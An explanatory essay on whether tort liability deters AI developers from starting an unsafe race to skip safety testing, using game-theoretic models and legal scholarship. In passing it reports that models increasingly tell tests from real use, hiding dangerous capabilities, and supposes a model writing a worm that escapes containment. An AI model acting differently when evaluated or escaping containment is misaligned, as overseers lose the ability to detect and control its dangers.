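# Liability for AI harms and the decision to start an unsafe race

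## What does liability have to do with starting an unsafe race?

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm that one causes to others. A driver who carelessly hits a cyclist, for example, owes the cyclist money under tort law, which lets private parties sue each other over wrongs other than broken contracts. Tort law compensates victims, but it also gives anyone who might have to pay a financial reason to prevent accidents. That reason may not be enough to stop a company building advanced AI from being the first to cut safety work. A developer with competitors close behind may gain a great deal from the cuts, while any damages award is uncertain and perhaps years away.

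### Two laboratories and three months of testing

An unsafe race is one in which developers skip safety work to advance faster than their rivals. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes two teams competing for the wealth or power that the better system would bring. Both take risks that society would regard as irresponsible, which can happen even when they understand the danger. *To regulate or not* (2019) models such a race mathematically, with two options for developers. Safe developers spend extra resources on precautions and move at a speed of 1. Unsafe developers save those resources and move faster, but their risk of a setback grows each time they ignore precautions.

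Suppose Laboratory A and Laboratory B each have a new model almost ready for release, and each plans three months of testing to find out, for example, whether the model would help a criminal break into computer networks. If A skipped the tests, it would save their cost and reach customers three months before B, but the untested model might do serious damage to people who never bought it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a model that writes a computer worm during a company's own experiments. The worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages property on millions of machines. Often no law would require A to finish its tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that most risk-management initiatives in the industry are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions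 have begun to require some practices by law.

Liability could affect three easily confused decisions in this story. The first is how much care to take, here how thoroughly A tests its model, a choice A would face even if B did not exist. The second is matching, or answering a rival's unsafe move by racing too. B faces this choice once A has released its untested model, because B must then either drop its own tests or finish them and fall further behind. The third is initiation, or making the first unsafe move while rivals are still developing safely, and in this story that choice is A's.

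Initiation matters most for preventing the race altogether, because without a first unsafe move there is nothing to match. The stakes also differ between the two decisions. When A decides whether to initiate, both laboratories are still testing. By the time B decides whether to match, A has already released its model, and B can no longer remove the danger A created by holding back its own.

### Negligence, strict liability and the judgment-proof problem

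Under negligence, a developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts judge what is reasonable by precedent, expert opinion and industry custom, and according to van der Merwe and colleagues, they treat a breach of safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. If three months of testing is normal practice, A's decision to skip it would look bad in court. This protection is somewhat fragile in a race, because custom is a weaker standard once every developer has dropped the same tests.

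Strict liability makes developers liable for harm even if they were careful. American courts apply one form of it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas or keeping wild animals. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo judged that courts are unlikely to extend it to AI makers under current law, at least while courts see AI as socially useful.

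A developer is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes, so damages beyond its assets do not deter it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000. To that person, the accident is no worse than one that costs $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility stands to lose only $100 million. Insurance raises this limit but does not remove it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has proposed using tort law against catastrophic AI risk, said that current insurance policies max out at around $10 billion.

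### Damages, fines and licences

Liability is one of several ways to discourage carelessness, and they differ mainly in when they take effect. Suppose A skips its tests and nothing goes wrong. A owes nobody anything in tort. A regulator who enforces a testing rule could still fine A, because the fine punishes the breach whether or not anyone is injured. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, lets regulators fine companies that fail to label certain AI-generated content. A licence takes effect even earlier, because A would need official permission before release, and the authority could withhold it until A produced its test results.

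Weil argued on AXRP for relying on damages because neither governments nor the leading laboratories yet know which steps make a powerful system safe. A licensing authority has to write those steps down, whereas a court can wait to see what went wrong and leave the developer, who has most of the expertise, to work out how to avoid it. He wants a company that doubts its system is safe to have a reason to wait six months for better tools, even though no rule mentions those tools.

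*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) makes the same comparison formally. In the model, the regulator cannot observe how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard for all of them. The best single standard suits a firm of average danger, so firms whose accidents would be unusually bad take too little care. Liability adapts to each firm's own risk, but it weakens when victims might not sue or the firm might not be able to pay. Shavell found that when liability is weakened, it is usually best to use both liability and regulation, or regulation alone if the weakening is severe enough.

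Shavell's companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer will be sued, and administrative cost. Developers of advanced AI know more about its risks than regulators do, which favours liability. But the damage from the worst accidents could exceed any company's assets, and victims may find it hard to trace an injury to a particular model, which favours regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that if they had to choose one tool, it should probably be regulation, with tort law filling the gap until rules exist and supplementing them afterwards.

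### The expected liability bill

What matters to A when it decides about the tests is the amount it can expect to pay if it skips them:

expected liability bill = probability of harm × size of harm × liability share

The liability share is the fraction of the harm that the developer pays for on average, after failed claims, settlements, caps and bankruptcy. Suppose that releasing the untested model carries a 10 percent chance of harm worth 60 units of money. The expected harm is 0.10 × 60 = 6 units, so A's expected bill is 6 units times its liability share. That bill is zero if A would escape payment entirely, 3 units if it would pay for half the harm on average, and 6 units if it would pay for all of it. These figures are illustrative.

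The formula is a simplified version of one in Shavell's 1983 model. There, a firm chooses its spending on care, *x*, to make the following sum as small as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min{*h*, *y*}

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises; *q* is the chance that victims sue; *h* is the harm; and *y* is the firm's assets. A firm that is sued pays min{*h*, *y*}, the smaller of the harm and its assets. The liability share is *q* × min{*h*, *y*} divided by *h*. If A has assets of 30 units and victims sue half the time, the share is 0.5 × 30/60, or one quarter, and A's expected bill is 1.5 units.

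The liability share depends on the size of the possible harm, which a single percentage doesn't show. If the possible harm were 600 units instead of 60, A's bill would still be 1.5 units, because A has no more to lose, and the liability share would drop to a fortieth. A legal rule can therefore give a developer a serious reason to avoid moderate accidents but almost no additional reason to avoid enormous ones.

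### Why economists expect liability to deter

Without liability, A leaves harm to outsiders out of its calculations. A and its customers agree on a price, but the owner of a computer that the worm destroys has no part in the deal. Economists call such a harm an externality. If A has to pay for the harm, it becomes one of A's own costs, which A must weigh against the savings from skipping the tests.

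Suppose a developer has no rivals, and three months of testing would cost it 4 units and remove the 10 percent risk completely. With no liability, testing saves the developer nothing, so a company that cares only about money skips it. With full liability, testing saves the developer an expected bill of 6 units, so it is worth doing. Testing breaks even when the developer must pay for two thirds of the harm, because the expected bill is then exactly 4 units.

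Shavell's survey of the field, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), sets out the general result, which he credits to a 1973 article by J. P. Brown. Under strict liability, injurers who pay for all the harm they cause take the level of care that minimises society's combined cost of precautions and accidents. Negligence leads to the same level of care if courts set the legal standard at that level.

The two rules differ when some risk remains after testing, as it usually will. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If testing reduces the chance of harm to 2 percent instead of zero, a developer that tests still expects to pay 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 units under strict liability at a full share, so testing saves it 4.8 units. Under negligence, a developer that tests counts as careful and pays nothing, so testing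 saves it the full 6 units. Negligence therefore gives a stronger incentive to test. In this example, it is enough to make testing worthwhile at a liability share of two thirds, while strict liability requires five sixths.

Negligence also has a drawback, because the victims bear the remaining 1.2 units of expected harm. A careful developer therefore has too little reason to ask whether it should release the model at all. Shavell distinguishes the level of care from the level of activity. A motorist, for example, chooses how carefully to drive and how often. Strict liability influences both choices, while negligence in practice influences mainly the level of care.

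The effect of liability depends on how likely the developer thinks harm is. If A thinks its untested model has a 2 percent chance of causing harm when the real chance is 10 percent, it will act as if its expected liability were one fifth of the correct amount, however well the courts work. In an extension of his 1983 model, Shavell found that such underestimation compounds the loss of deterrence that occurs when developers have limited assets or victims don't sue.

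### What a rival changes

The lone developer's tests cost 4 units whatever anyone else does. With B in the market, A must also count the lead it gives up by testing, and the value of that lead depends on B's next move. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which a firm that cuts safety raises its chance of winning and encourages its competitors to cut safety too. Van der Merwe and colleagues likewise warn that one company's irresponsible practices could spread by weakening other companies' reasons for caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the idea that pressure from a rival matters, as participants who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead.

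Fear of a disaster does not necessarily restrain competitors in a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt every player equally, whoever caused it, so its cost cancels out when each player compares its options. Well-designed private liability does not cancel out, because it falls on the party that deployed the unsafe system. But it corrects only part of the incentive to race, because a developer that pays for every injury can still want to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes this incentive to win from the harm that a laboratory's risks impose on others.

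A second racer also makes it harder to say who pays. Shavell's 2005 survey gives the example of two drivers who race each other and force a third car off the road. Under strict liability, the court divides the damages, so each driver pays for less than the full harm and takes too little care. Under negligence, two careless drivers share the damages, but if only one was careless, that driver pays them all. By the same rule, laboratory A could owe all 60 units if B has kept testing, but perhaps only 30 for the same accident if B has joined the race and contributed to it.

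B is liable as well, and A can take that into account. If A expects B to drop its own tests as soon as A does, A gains little by moving first, because it will soon lose its lead. Moderate liability might persuade B to keep testing even after A has stopped, and A could then count on keeping its lead. So a moderate amount of liability could, in principle, make the first unsafe move more likely than a small amount would. This pattern is called the liability valley.

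## When does liability deter a developer from racing?

An expected liability bill deters Laboratory A from racing only if it exceeds what A gains by racing, and that gain depends on what Laboratory B does. In an example with invented numbers, each laboratory either finishes its tests or races. If both test, each earns 5 units. If both race, each earns 4, because neither gets a lead and both sell a worse product. If only one races, it earns 9 and the other earns 2. A laboratory that races must also pay its expected liability bill, *x*, and one that tests pays nothing.

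| | B tests | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 9 − *x* |
| A races | A gets 9 − *x*, B gets 2 | A gets 4 − *x*, B gets 4 − *x* |

### When neither laboratory can see the other

Suppose A and B choose at the same time and in secret, so A has to consider both of B's options. If B is testing, A earns 5 by testing and 9 by racing, so it takes a bill above 4 to deter A from racing. If B is racing, A earns 2 by testing and 4 by racing, so a bill above 2 is enough. The same reasoning applies to B.

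When *x* is below 2, both laboratories race, regardless of what each expects the other to do. When *x* is between 2 and 4, a laboratory benefits from racing only if the other tests, so one races and the other tests. Above 4, neither races. In the earlier example, an untested model carries an expected harm of 6 units, so the two limits correspond to liability shares of one third and two thirds. At a share of one half, a laboratory's expected liability is 3 units, which is enough to deter it from joining a race but not from starting one.

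In the middle range, the numbers don't determine which laboratory races. If A and B have no way to agree on which one races, there is also an equilibrium in which each races with probability (4 − *x*)/2, which is 75 percent at a bill of 2.5, 50 percent at 3 and 25 percent at 3.5. More liability therefore either reduces racing here or leaves it unchanged.

The limits depend on how much the slower laboratory earns. If it earned nothing instead of 2, A would gain 4 by matching a rival's race as well as by starting one, and both laboratories would race at any liability below 4. Deterring the second racer therefore takes heavier liability in a winner-take-all market, even though the gain from starting the race is the same.

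### A disaster that hits everyone

In the table, a disaster affects A and B only through the damages they must pay. A severe enough disaster would also hurt them directly. David Tan explains in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (first posted in December 2025) why even the risk of direct harm may not deter them.

Tan's model has two players, and it ends when one of them, the leader, deploys an advanced AI system. The system works as intended with probability π, in which case it is worth *V*. Otherwise a disaster costs each player *D*, including the follower, who deployed nothing. The leader also spends *I* on the investment. In the simplest version the follower gets no share of the value, so the two players can expect:

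leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*

A player would rather lead than follow when the first amount is larger than the second. Both amounts include the expected loss from the disaster, (1 − π)*D*, so it cancels out and the condition becomes π*V* > *I*. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect the choice between leading and following.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system works with probability 80 percent, a disaster costs each player 100 and the investment costs 8. Leading is better than following if the system is worth more than 10. But the leader expects to profit only if the system is worth more than 35, because the gains must also cover an expected loss of 20 from the disaster. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the system is worth 20, the leader expects to lose 12 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each player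 wants to deploy first even though doing so loses money. Doubling the damage to 200 raises the break-even value to 60, but leading is still better than following above 10, so the region grows.

A developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra incentive to race. Suppose it believes that its own system has an 80 percent chance of working and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. It then expects to lose 28 by deploying even a worthless system, but 30 by letting the rival go first. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster.

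All of this assumes that if one player holds back, the other will deploy anyway. Tan says he is modelling a race already under way, and contrasts it with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players decide beforehand whether to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the advantage of moving first.

The opening table gives the same contrast if there is no liability and any racing, by one laboratory or both, brings each an expected loss of 5. If B is racing, A gets −3 by testing and −1 by racing, so A races, whatever the size of the shared loss. If B is testing, A gets 5 by testing and 4 by racing, so A tests. The prospect of a shared disaster can therefore deter a laboratory from starting a race but not from joining one. This protection lasts only as long as each laboratory trusts the other to keep testing.

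### Why the threshold is twice the damage

Tan's first remedy is a private liability, *D*ₚ, that only the leader pays if its system fails. The leader then deploys when:

π*V* > *I* + (1 − π)*D*ₚ

Tan compares this with the choice of a social planner who adds the two players' payoffs together. The planner counts the disaster twice, once for each player, and deploys when:

π*V* > *I* + 2(1 − π)*D*

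The two conditions are the same when *D*ₚ = 2*D*. In the numerical example, a liability of 200 raises the leader's threshold for deployment from 10 to 60, which is also the planner's threshold. The liability has to be twice the damage because the leader ignores both its rival's loss and its own, which it expects to suffer whoever deploys.

Tan describes 2*D* as the liability that eliminates the suicide region, but *D* is enough under his definition of the region. The region originally ended at 35, the leader's break-even value, and a liability of 100, or *D*, raises the trigger to that point. The second 100 raises it to the planner's threshold. However, the planner counts only the two players, and a disaster would surely harm everybody else too, so the right figure would be higher than 2*D*.

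Tan also claims that partial liability narrows the dangerous region. In the example, a liability of 50 raises the trigger from 10 to 22.5, which halves the distance to the original break-even value of 35. However, the leader's liability payment is also a loss, and counting it raises the break-even value to 47.5. The region then moves up but keeps its original width of 25. On either reading the trigger is higher, so players who would have deployed systems worth between 10 and 22.5 no longer do so. Every increase in liability raises the trigger further, and no intermediate amount backfires. This is partly because the game ends before the follower can respond to the first deployment, so liability cannot change its response.

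### Making a developer pay before the disaster

Tan accepts that no company or government could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that the worst disasters would leave nobody to collect. He therefore wants payment to depend on an earlier event, deployment without an independent safety certificate. Before deploying, the developer would put money into an escrow account with an independent custodian, or into a catastrophe bond, which holds the money in a separate legal entity. It would forfeit the money if it deployed without the certificate, whether or not a disaster followed, and get it back after a safe deployment. The money would also be protected if the developer later went bankrupt.

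In Tan's formula, the leader pays only if the system fails, which has a probability of 20 percent in the example, but under his proposed rule, a leader without a certificate is certain to lose its deposit. A certain loss of 40 deters as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 200, so the deposit needs to be only 2(1 − π)*D*, a fifth of the amount he derives. This smaller deposit is easier to afford, but it may still be more than a developer could pay.

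The certain forfeit is also closer to a fine than to liability. Someone has to specify in advance what a system must do to earn a certificate, and Tan acknowledges that the deposits won't work without safety checks that outsiders can audit. Someone must also be able to make the developer post the money before it deploys the system. An authority with that power could perhaps refuse permission to deploy instead.

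Tan gives two reasons to think that the threat of losing a deposit would deter developers from risking extinction as well as smaller accidents. The first is that a developer cannot assign reliable odds to survivable and unsurvivable disasters, so it cannot rationally dismiss the latter. The second is that both come from the same flaw, a system whose goals differ from those its makers intended. The second reason is more convincing, since a test that catches the flaw prevents both kinds of disaster, provided the certificate tests for the right flaw. But it offers less support for ordinary liability, which applies only after harm occurs, because a developer that expects its failures to be either trivial or fatal to everyone expects to pay very little.

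Tan doubts that liability alone would be enough. A developer that expects to lose all influence if it comes second may consider winning worth the forfeited deposit. He therefore also proposes sharing the prize. In the numerical example, promising the follower about 42 percent of the system's value would raise the trigger to 60 without any liability.

### The prize and the hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a paper by the economist Li Gan dated November 2026, can be used to work out how much racing would remain if developers had to count the harm they impose on each other.

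In Gan's model, three laboratories divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers during what he calls the takeoff period. This period begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys all three businesses. At full speed, with half of all computing power going to capability research, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan takes these figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations rather than estimates.

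He then adjusts how much arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize, until three competing laboratories choose exactly that speed. In the resulting contest, a lead gives only a moderate advantage. A laboratory one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are tied.

Gan measures the incentive to race by how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a laboratory will accept it. If one rule bound all the laboratories, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would be enough to offset the income they postpone by waiting. A competing laboratory requires 8.25 points. The first 0.25 again offsets the postponed income. Another 0.50 is needed because each laboratory bears only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, so the reduction must be three times as large to justify the same delay.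 The remaining 7.5 points come from competition for the prize.

The table below gives the results when Gan removes one of these forces or both.

| Situation | Hazard reduction needed for a month's delay (points) | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 8.25 | 50% | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard it adds, but the contest remains | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
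| No contest, but each counts only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule for all | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan does not apply this split to liability, but the second row is the closest match because liability does not change the prize. If liability worked perfectly on the harm that laboratories do to each other, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent. That is 42 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove, or about 61 percent, and the contest accounts for the rest.

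These figures depend heavily on the order of removal. When Gan removes the contest first, that step closes 91 percent of the gap and leaves 9 percent for the harm to others, compared with 61 percent when the harm to others is removed first. The order matters because the two forces multiply. The contest by itself makes a month of speed worth 2.5 points to a laboratory, and because the laboratory counts only a third of the hazard, the 2.5 becomes 7.5. Removing either force shrinks the product, so whichever is removed first accounts for most of the gap. An advocate of liability could cite 61 percent and a sceptic 9 percent from the same model, but 61 percent is the relevant figure for a government that introduces liability while the contest continues. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap and the harm to others 35 percent.

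Liability appears to close a larger share of the gap when AI is less dangerous to begin with, although there is less danger to remove. When Gan sets the full-speed probability of catastrophe at 25 percent, making laboratories count the full hazard closes 80 percent of the gap on its own and lowers the probability to about 8 percent.

Damages larger than the harm to other laboratories could also offset part of the pressure from the contest. Laboratories that count the full hazard still demand a reduction of 2.75 points, eleven times the 0.25 that a common rule requires. A rough extension of Gan's formula therefore suggests that they would have to count the hazard about eleven times over to choose the same pace as under a common rule. This assumes that damages affect a laboratory's choice in the same way as the risk of losing its business. Some of the extra damages would be legitimate compensation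 for harm to everyone else, because Gan's hazard covers only the laboratories' losses.

The size of the contest in this model is partly an artefact of Gan's method, which fixes the speed of the race in advance and attributes to the contest whatever the other forces cannot explain. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, makes laboratories choose the assumed speed. So the exact percentages are not very reliable. But the multiplication does not depend on them, and it is the more useful finding for liability.

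Two of Gan's other experiments bear on how a liability rule should work. In one, he requires every laboratory to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power. The laboratories respond by increasing capability research to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. It would be 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety spending. If courts judged negligence by safety budgets, a laboratory might similarly meet the standard and then speed up. In the other experiment, one laboratory slows to the common-rule pace on its own. Its rivals reduce their capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Liability that reached only one of the three laboratories, perhaps because the others were outside the court's jurisdiction, would probably reduce the risk about as little.

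Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, reach a related conclusion using a different model, in which two firms decide whether to release a possibly unsafe product now or test it first and release it later. A firm that releases early gets a larger share of the market and pays for part of any harm. They find that, for a firm without rivals, liability should match the firm's share of the benefits. For example, a firm that keeps a quarter of the value it creates as profit should pay for a quarter of the harm. Full liability would make it too slow to release, because it would bear all of the harm and collect only a quarter of the benefit.

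Liability can make early release less profitable than testing for two firms combined and still fail to stop it. In the opening table, A and B together earn 10 if both test and 11 − *x* if one races, where *x* is the liability bill. Any bill above 1 therefore makes mutual testing best for the pair, but at least one firm keeps racing until the bill reaches 4. Between 1 and 4, both would sign an agreement to test if someone could enforce it and they could divide the proceeds.

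Choi and colleagues find that this kind of race becomes more likely as the first-mover advantage grows and as the firms' technologies become more alike. At somewhat higher risk, they find the opposite problem, in which each firm waits for the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. At still higher risk, neither firm releases early, with or without competition. They recommend liability to align the firms' joint interests with society's, and then measures to reduce the first-mover advantage. They also see a case for direct regulation, because governments may have few such measures.

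### When penalties help and when they are excessive

The computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues attached losses to unsafe development in a series of evolutionary models from 2019 to 2021. Developers in these models copy whichever strategies earn more, and the researchers calculate which strategy comes to dominate. In *To regulate or not*, unsafe developers risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. In each round they also risk being found out, in which case they earn nothing for that round.

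In a short race, the final prize is much larger than any income along the way. Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If everyone is unsafe, they reach the prize sooner but may lose it to a setback. Developers as a group are better off safe if the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or one third. But safe play spreads through the population only if that probability is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78 percent. The thresholds differ because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize when it meets a safe one.

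Han's team calls the range between one third and 78 percent the dilemma zone. Penalties for unsafe play help in this range. Above 78 percent, two competing developers are careful without penalties. Below one third, speed is worth the risk for the developers as a group, so a penalty that slows them down is excessive. In races among more than two developers, the dilemma zone also covers the range above 78 percent.

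A setback in this model takes all of a developer's winnings, as a court judgment might. Even a 60 percent chance of such a setback is not enough to stop unsafe play in a short race, and most liability proposals concern harms that are much less likely. The model leaves out other assets that a real developer might lose, but its result suggests that damages may fail to deter a developer when the prize is large enough.

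Losing income when unsafe play is discovered matters even less in a short race, because one round's income is trivial next to the prize. It matters much more in a long race, where developers depend on that income. Han's team found that in long races a high enough chance of either discovery or a setback makes unsafe play rare, and concluded that holding developers responsible for bad outcomes would limit it. They also found that in some long races developers were more careful than was good for them as a group, and less monitoring raised their average payoff.

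*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which competitors do the punishing. A safe developer that sees a rival behave unsafely can slow the rival down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research, but this also slows the safe developer. If the punishment is severe enough to stop both of them completely, safe developers who punish have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone. Milder punishment helps in part of the zone.

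In low-risk races, punishment that is strong and places little burden on the punisher suppresses fast development that would have left the developers better off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards that speed up safe developers avoid this problem, but they usually work less well in the dilemma zone. The researchers therefore suggest rewards when a technology's risk is unknown, and penalties once the risk is clearly high.

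These findings do not apply directly to liability. The researchers measure social welfare by the competitors' average payoff, which leaves out harm to outsiders. Counting that harm would widen the range in which penalties help. The punishments in the 2020 model also apply to unsafe conduct however small the danger, whereas expected liability falls as the danger falls. Over-regulation is therefore a more serious objection to fixed penalties, including Tan's forfeited deposits, than to liability for harm.

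Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, tried to avoid excessive penalties without first measuring the risk. Developers in this version can promise each other to act safely. Those who promise and then cheat face a penalty from either a competitor or an institution, while those who openly refuse to promise face none. In low-risk races, developers who refuse come to dominate, and fast development continues. In the dilemma zone, the promises reduce unsafe play, although cheats can survive if the penalty is too weak or too burdensome to impose.

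Openly refusing to promise safe play carries no penalty, but it is unattractive in much of the dilemma zone because developers who are willing to promise will race against anyone who refuses. The fear of that response deters open refusal, just as the penalty deters cheating. Liability for all unsafe play would make it more expensive to race in response, which becomes important once developers can see and answer each other's moves.

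## Can a middling amount of liability make starting a race more likely?

A middling amount of liability can make the first unsafe move more likely if the rival laboratory sees that move in time to respond. The payoffs are the same as in the last section: each laboratory gets 5 units if both test and 4 if both race, and if only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 2. A laboratory that races also pays its expected liability bill, *x*. But this time Laboratory A cannot race in secret, so it has to predict how Laboratory B will respond before it drops its tests.

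Once A has started, B gets 4 − *x* by matching and 2 by finishing its tests, so B matches only if *x* is below 2. A gets 4 − *x* if B matches and 9 − *x* if B finishes its tests, and compares that with the 5 units it earns if neither laboratory starts.

| Expected bill | Liability share | B's response if A starts | A's payoff from starting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one sixth | Matches, because 3 is more than 2 | 3 | Nobody starts |
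| 3 | one half | Keeps testing, because 2 is more than 1 | 6 | Someone starts |
| 5 | five sixths | Keeps testing, because 2 is more than −1 | 4 | Nobody starts |

At any bill between 2 and 4 units, one laboratory starts the race. It could be either A or B, since both face the same numbers. Below 2 or above 4, neither starts, provided that each trusts the other to keep testing. With an expected harm of 6 units, the dangerous range, called the liability valley, runs from a liability share of one third to two thirds.

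At low liability, A holds back because it expects B to match. B gains only 2 units by matching, while A gains 4 by racing alone, so a bill that rises equally for both deters B first. A bill of 3 deters B from matching but not A from racing, which raises the number of racers from none to one. When moves were secret, A had no reason to fear that B would match, and the same bill reduced the number of racers from two to one.

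Outsiders are also worse off in this middle range of liability. When laboratories must pay for half of the harm they cause, one laboratory races and causes an expected harm of 6 units, and the victims are compensated for 3. If laboratories had to pay for only one sixth, victims would be compensated for less of any harm, but no laboratory would race, so no harm would occur.

### Whose bill matters

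The valley is a range of bills, so the liability percentages that fall inside it depend on how dangerous the untested model is. If the expected harm were 3 units instead of 6, full liability would mean a bill of 3, which is inside the valley. If the expected harm were 1.5 units, B would be willing to match even under full liability. If it were 60 units, the valley would lie between shares of one thirtieth and one fifteenth.

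A and B may also face different bills. A starts if its own bill is below 4 and B's bill is above 2. Suppose A is a small company with few assets and a bill of 1, while B is a wealthy company with a bill of 5. Neither bill is between 2 and 4, but A still starts because it knows B won't match. If B's bill were also 1, A would hold back because B would match.

The result also depends on how courts divide damages. The table assumes that each laboratory pays for the harm its own model causes. Suppose instead that two racing laboratories contribute to a single accident and a court splits the damages equally, as with the two drivers in Shavell's example. B then pays only *x*/2 if it matches, so it will match at any bill below 4. Once the bill is high enough to stop B from matching, A no longer gains by racing alone, so the valley disappears.

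### The general condition

For any payoffs of this kind, starting a race pays when:

(both race − left behind) < *x* < (race alone − both safe)

The left side is a laboratory's gain from matching, before liability, and the right side is its gain from starting a race that nobody joins. In the example, these are 4 − 2 = 2 and 9 − 5 = 4. The condition assumes that racing together is worse than testing together. It also requires the gain from starting to exceed the gain from matching, because otherwise no bill lies between them.

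Many race models don't meet the requirement that the gain from starting a race exceed the gain from matching a rival who has started one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a standard payoff table to set out the view they oppose, that nations should race to build AI as capable as the best humans. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. The gain from matching is 2, but the gain from starting is only 1. If racers had to pay for liability, a rising bill would remove the gain from starting before it removed the gain from matching, so a middling amount of liability would not make starting a race more likely.

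Both tables show prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The tables rank the four outcomes in the same order. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution against relying much on their numbers beyond that order, and the order alone doesn't determine whether a valley exists.

The running example also has no valley if the market is winner-take-all. If the slower laboratory earned nothing instead of 2, B would gain 4 by matching A, so it would match at any liability bill that left A a reason to start. As explained in the last section, such a market makes it harder to deter a second racer. When moves are visible, this can help prevent the race, because A knows that B will match.

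If racing together is better than testing together, the threat that B will match does less to deter A, even without liability. Suppose mutual racing were worth 5.5 units instead of 4. With no liability, A would start even though it expected B to match. A bill between 0.5 and 3.5 would deter A, but with a bill between 3.5 and 4 A would start, because B would no longer match. Any bill above 4 would deter A. Raising the bill can therefore still make a race more likely, but moderate liability is no longer worse than none. If mutual racing were worth 6 or more, raising the bill would never lead A to start.

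Some heads of AI companies say they would prefer mutual restraint. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), cites an exchange from January 2026 in which Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if all his competitors were certain to join it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Such remarks are weak evidence of that preference, since a company risks little by endorsing a pause it doesn't expect to happen.

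### When the first mover is unsure of the response

The sharp limits at 2 and 4 assume that A knows exactly what B gains by matching. If A can only guess, and puts the probability of a match at *m*, its expected payoff from starting is:

9 − *x* − 5*m*

The 5 is how much A loses when B matches, because A's payoff is lower when both race than when A races alone. An additional unit of liability directly reduces A's payoff by one unit, but it also makes B less likely to match. Starting therefore becomes more attractive whenever the additional unit lowers the probability of a match by more than 20 percentage points.

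Suppose A thinks B's gain from matching is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3. A is then certain that B will match if the bill is 1, sees an even chance if it is 2, and is certain that B won't if it is 3. A's expected payoff from starting rises from 3 to 4.5 to 6 across these three bills, then falls to 5 at a bill of 4. A starts when the bill is between about 2.3 and 4, so the valley is slightly narrower.

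If A thought B's gain could be anywhere between 0 and 6, each unit of liability would lower the probability of a match by only 17 percentage points. A's payoff from starting would then fall slowly as liability rose, with no valley. So the valley requires A to predict B's response fairly well.

### When the rival answers late

B may need time to discover that A has stopped testing, and more time to respond. Suppose that until B can respond, A earns at the rate of a lone racer and B at the rate of a laboratory left behind. If B then stops testing too, both earn at the rate for mutual racing. A laboratory that races at any point pays the full liability cost.

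| Part of the contest that passes before B can respond | Bills at which someone starts |
|---|---|
| None | 2 to 4 |
| 10% | 1.8 to 4 |
| 30% | below 0.5, and 1.4 to 4 |
| 50% | any bill below 4 |

At a delay of 30 percent, A earns 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.5 units with no liability, so it starts even though it expects B to match. A bill of 1 deters A, but a bill of 2 does not, because B would no longer think it worthwhile to match for the rest of the contest. Once the delay exceeds about 43 percent, only a bill above 4 deters A.

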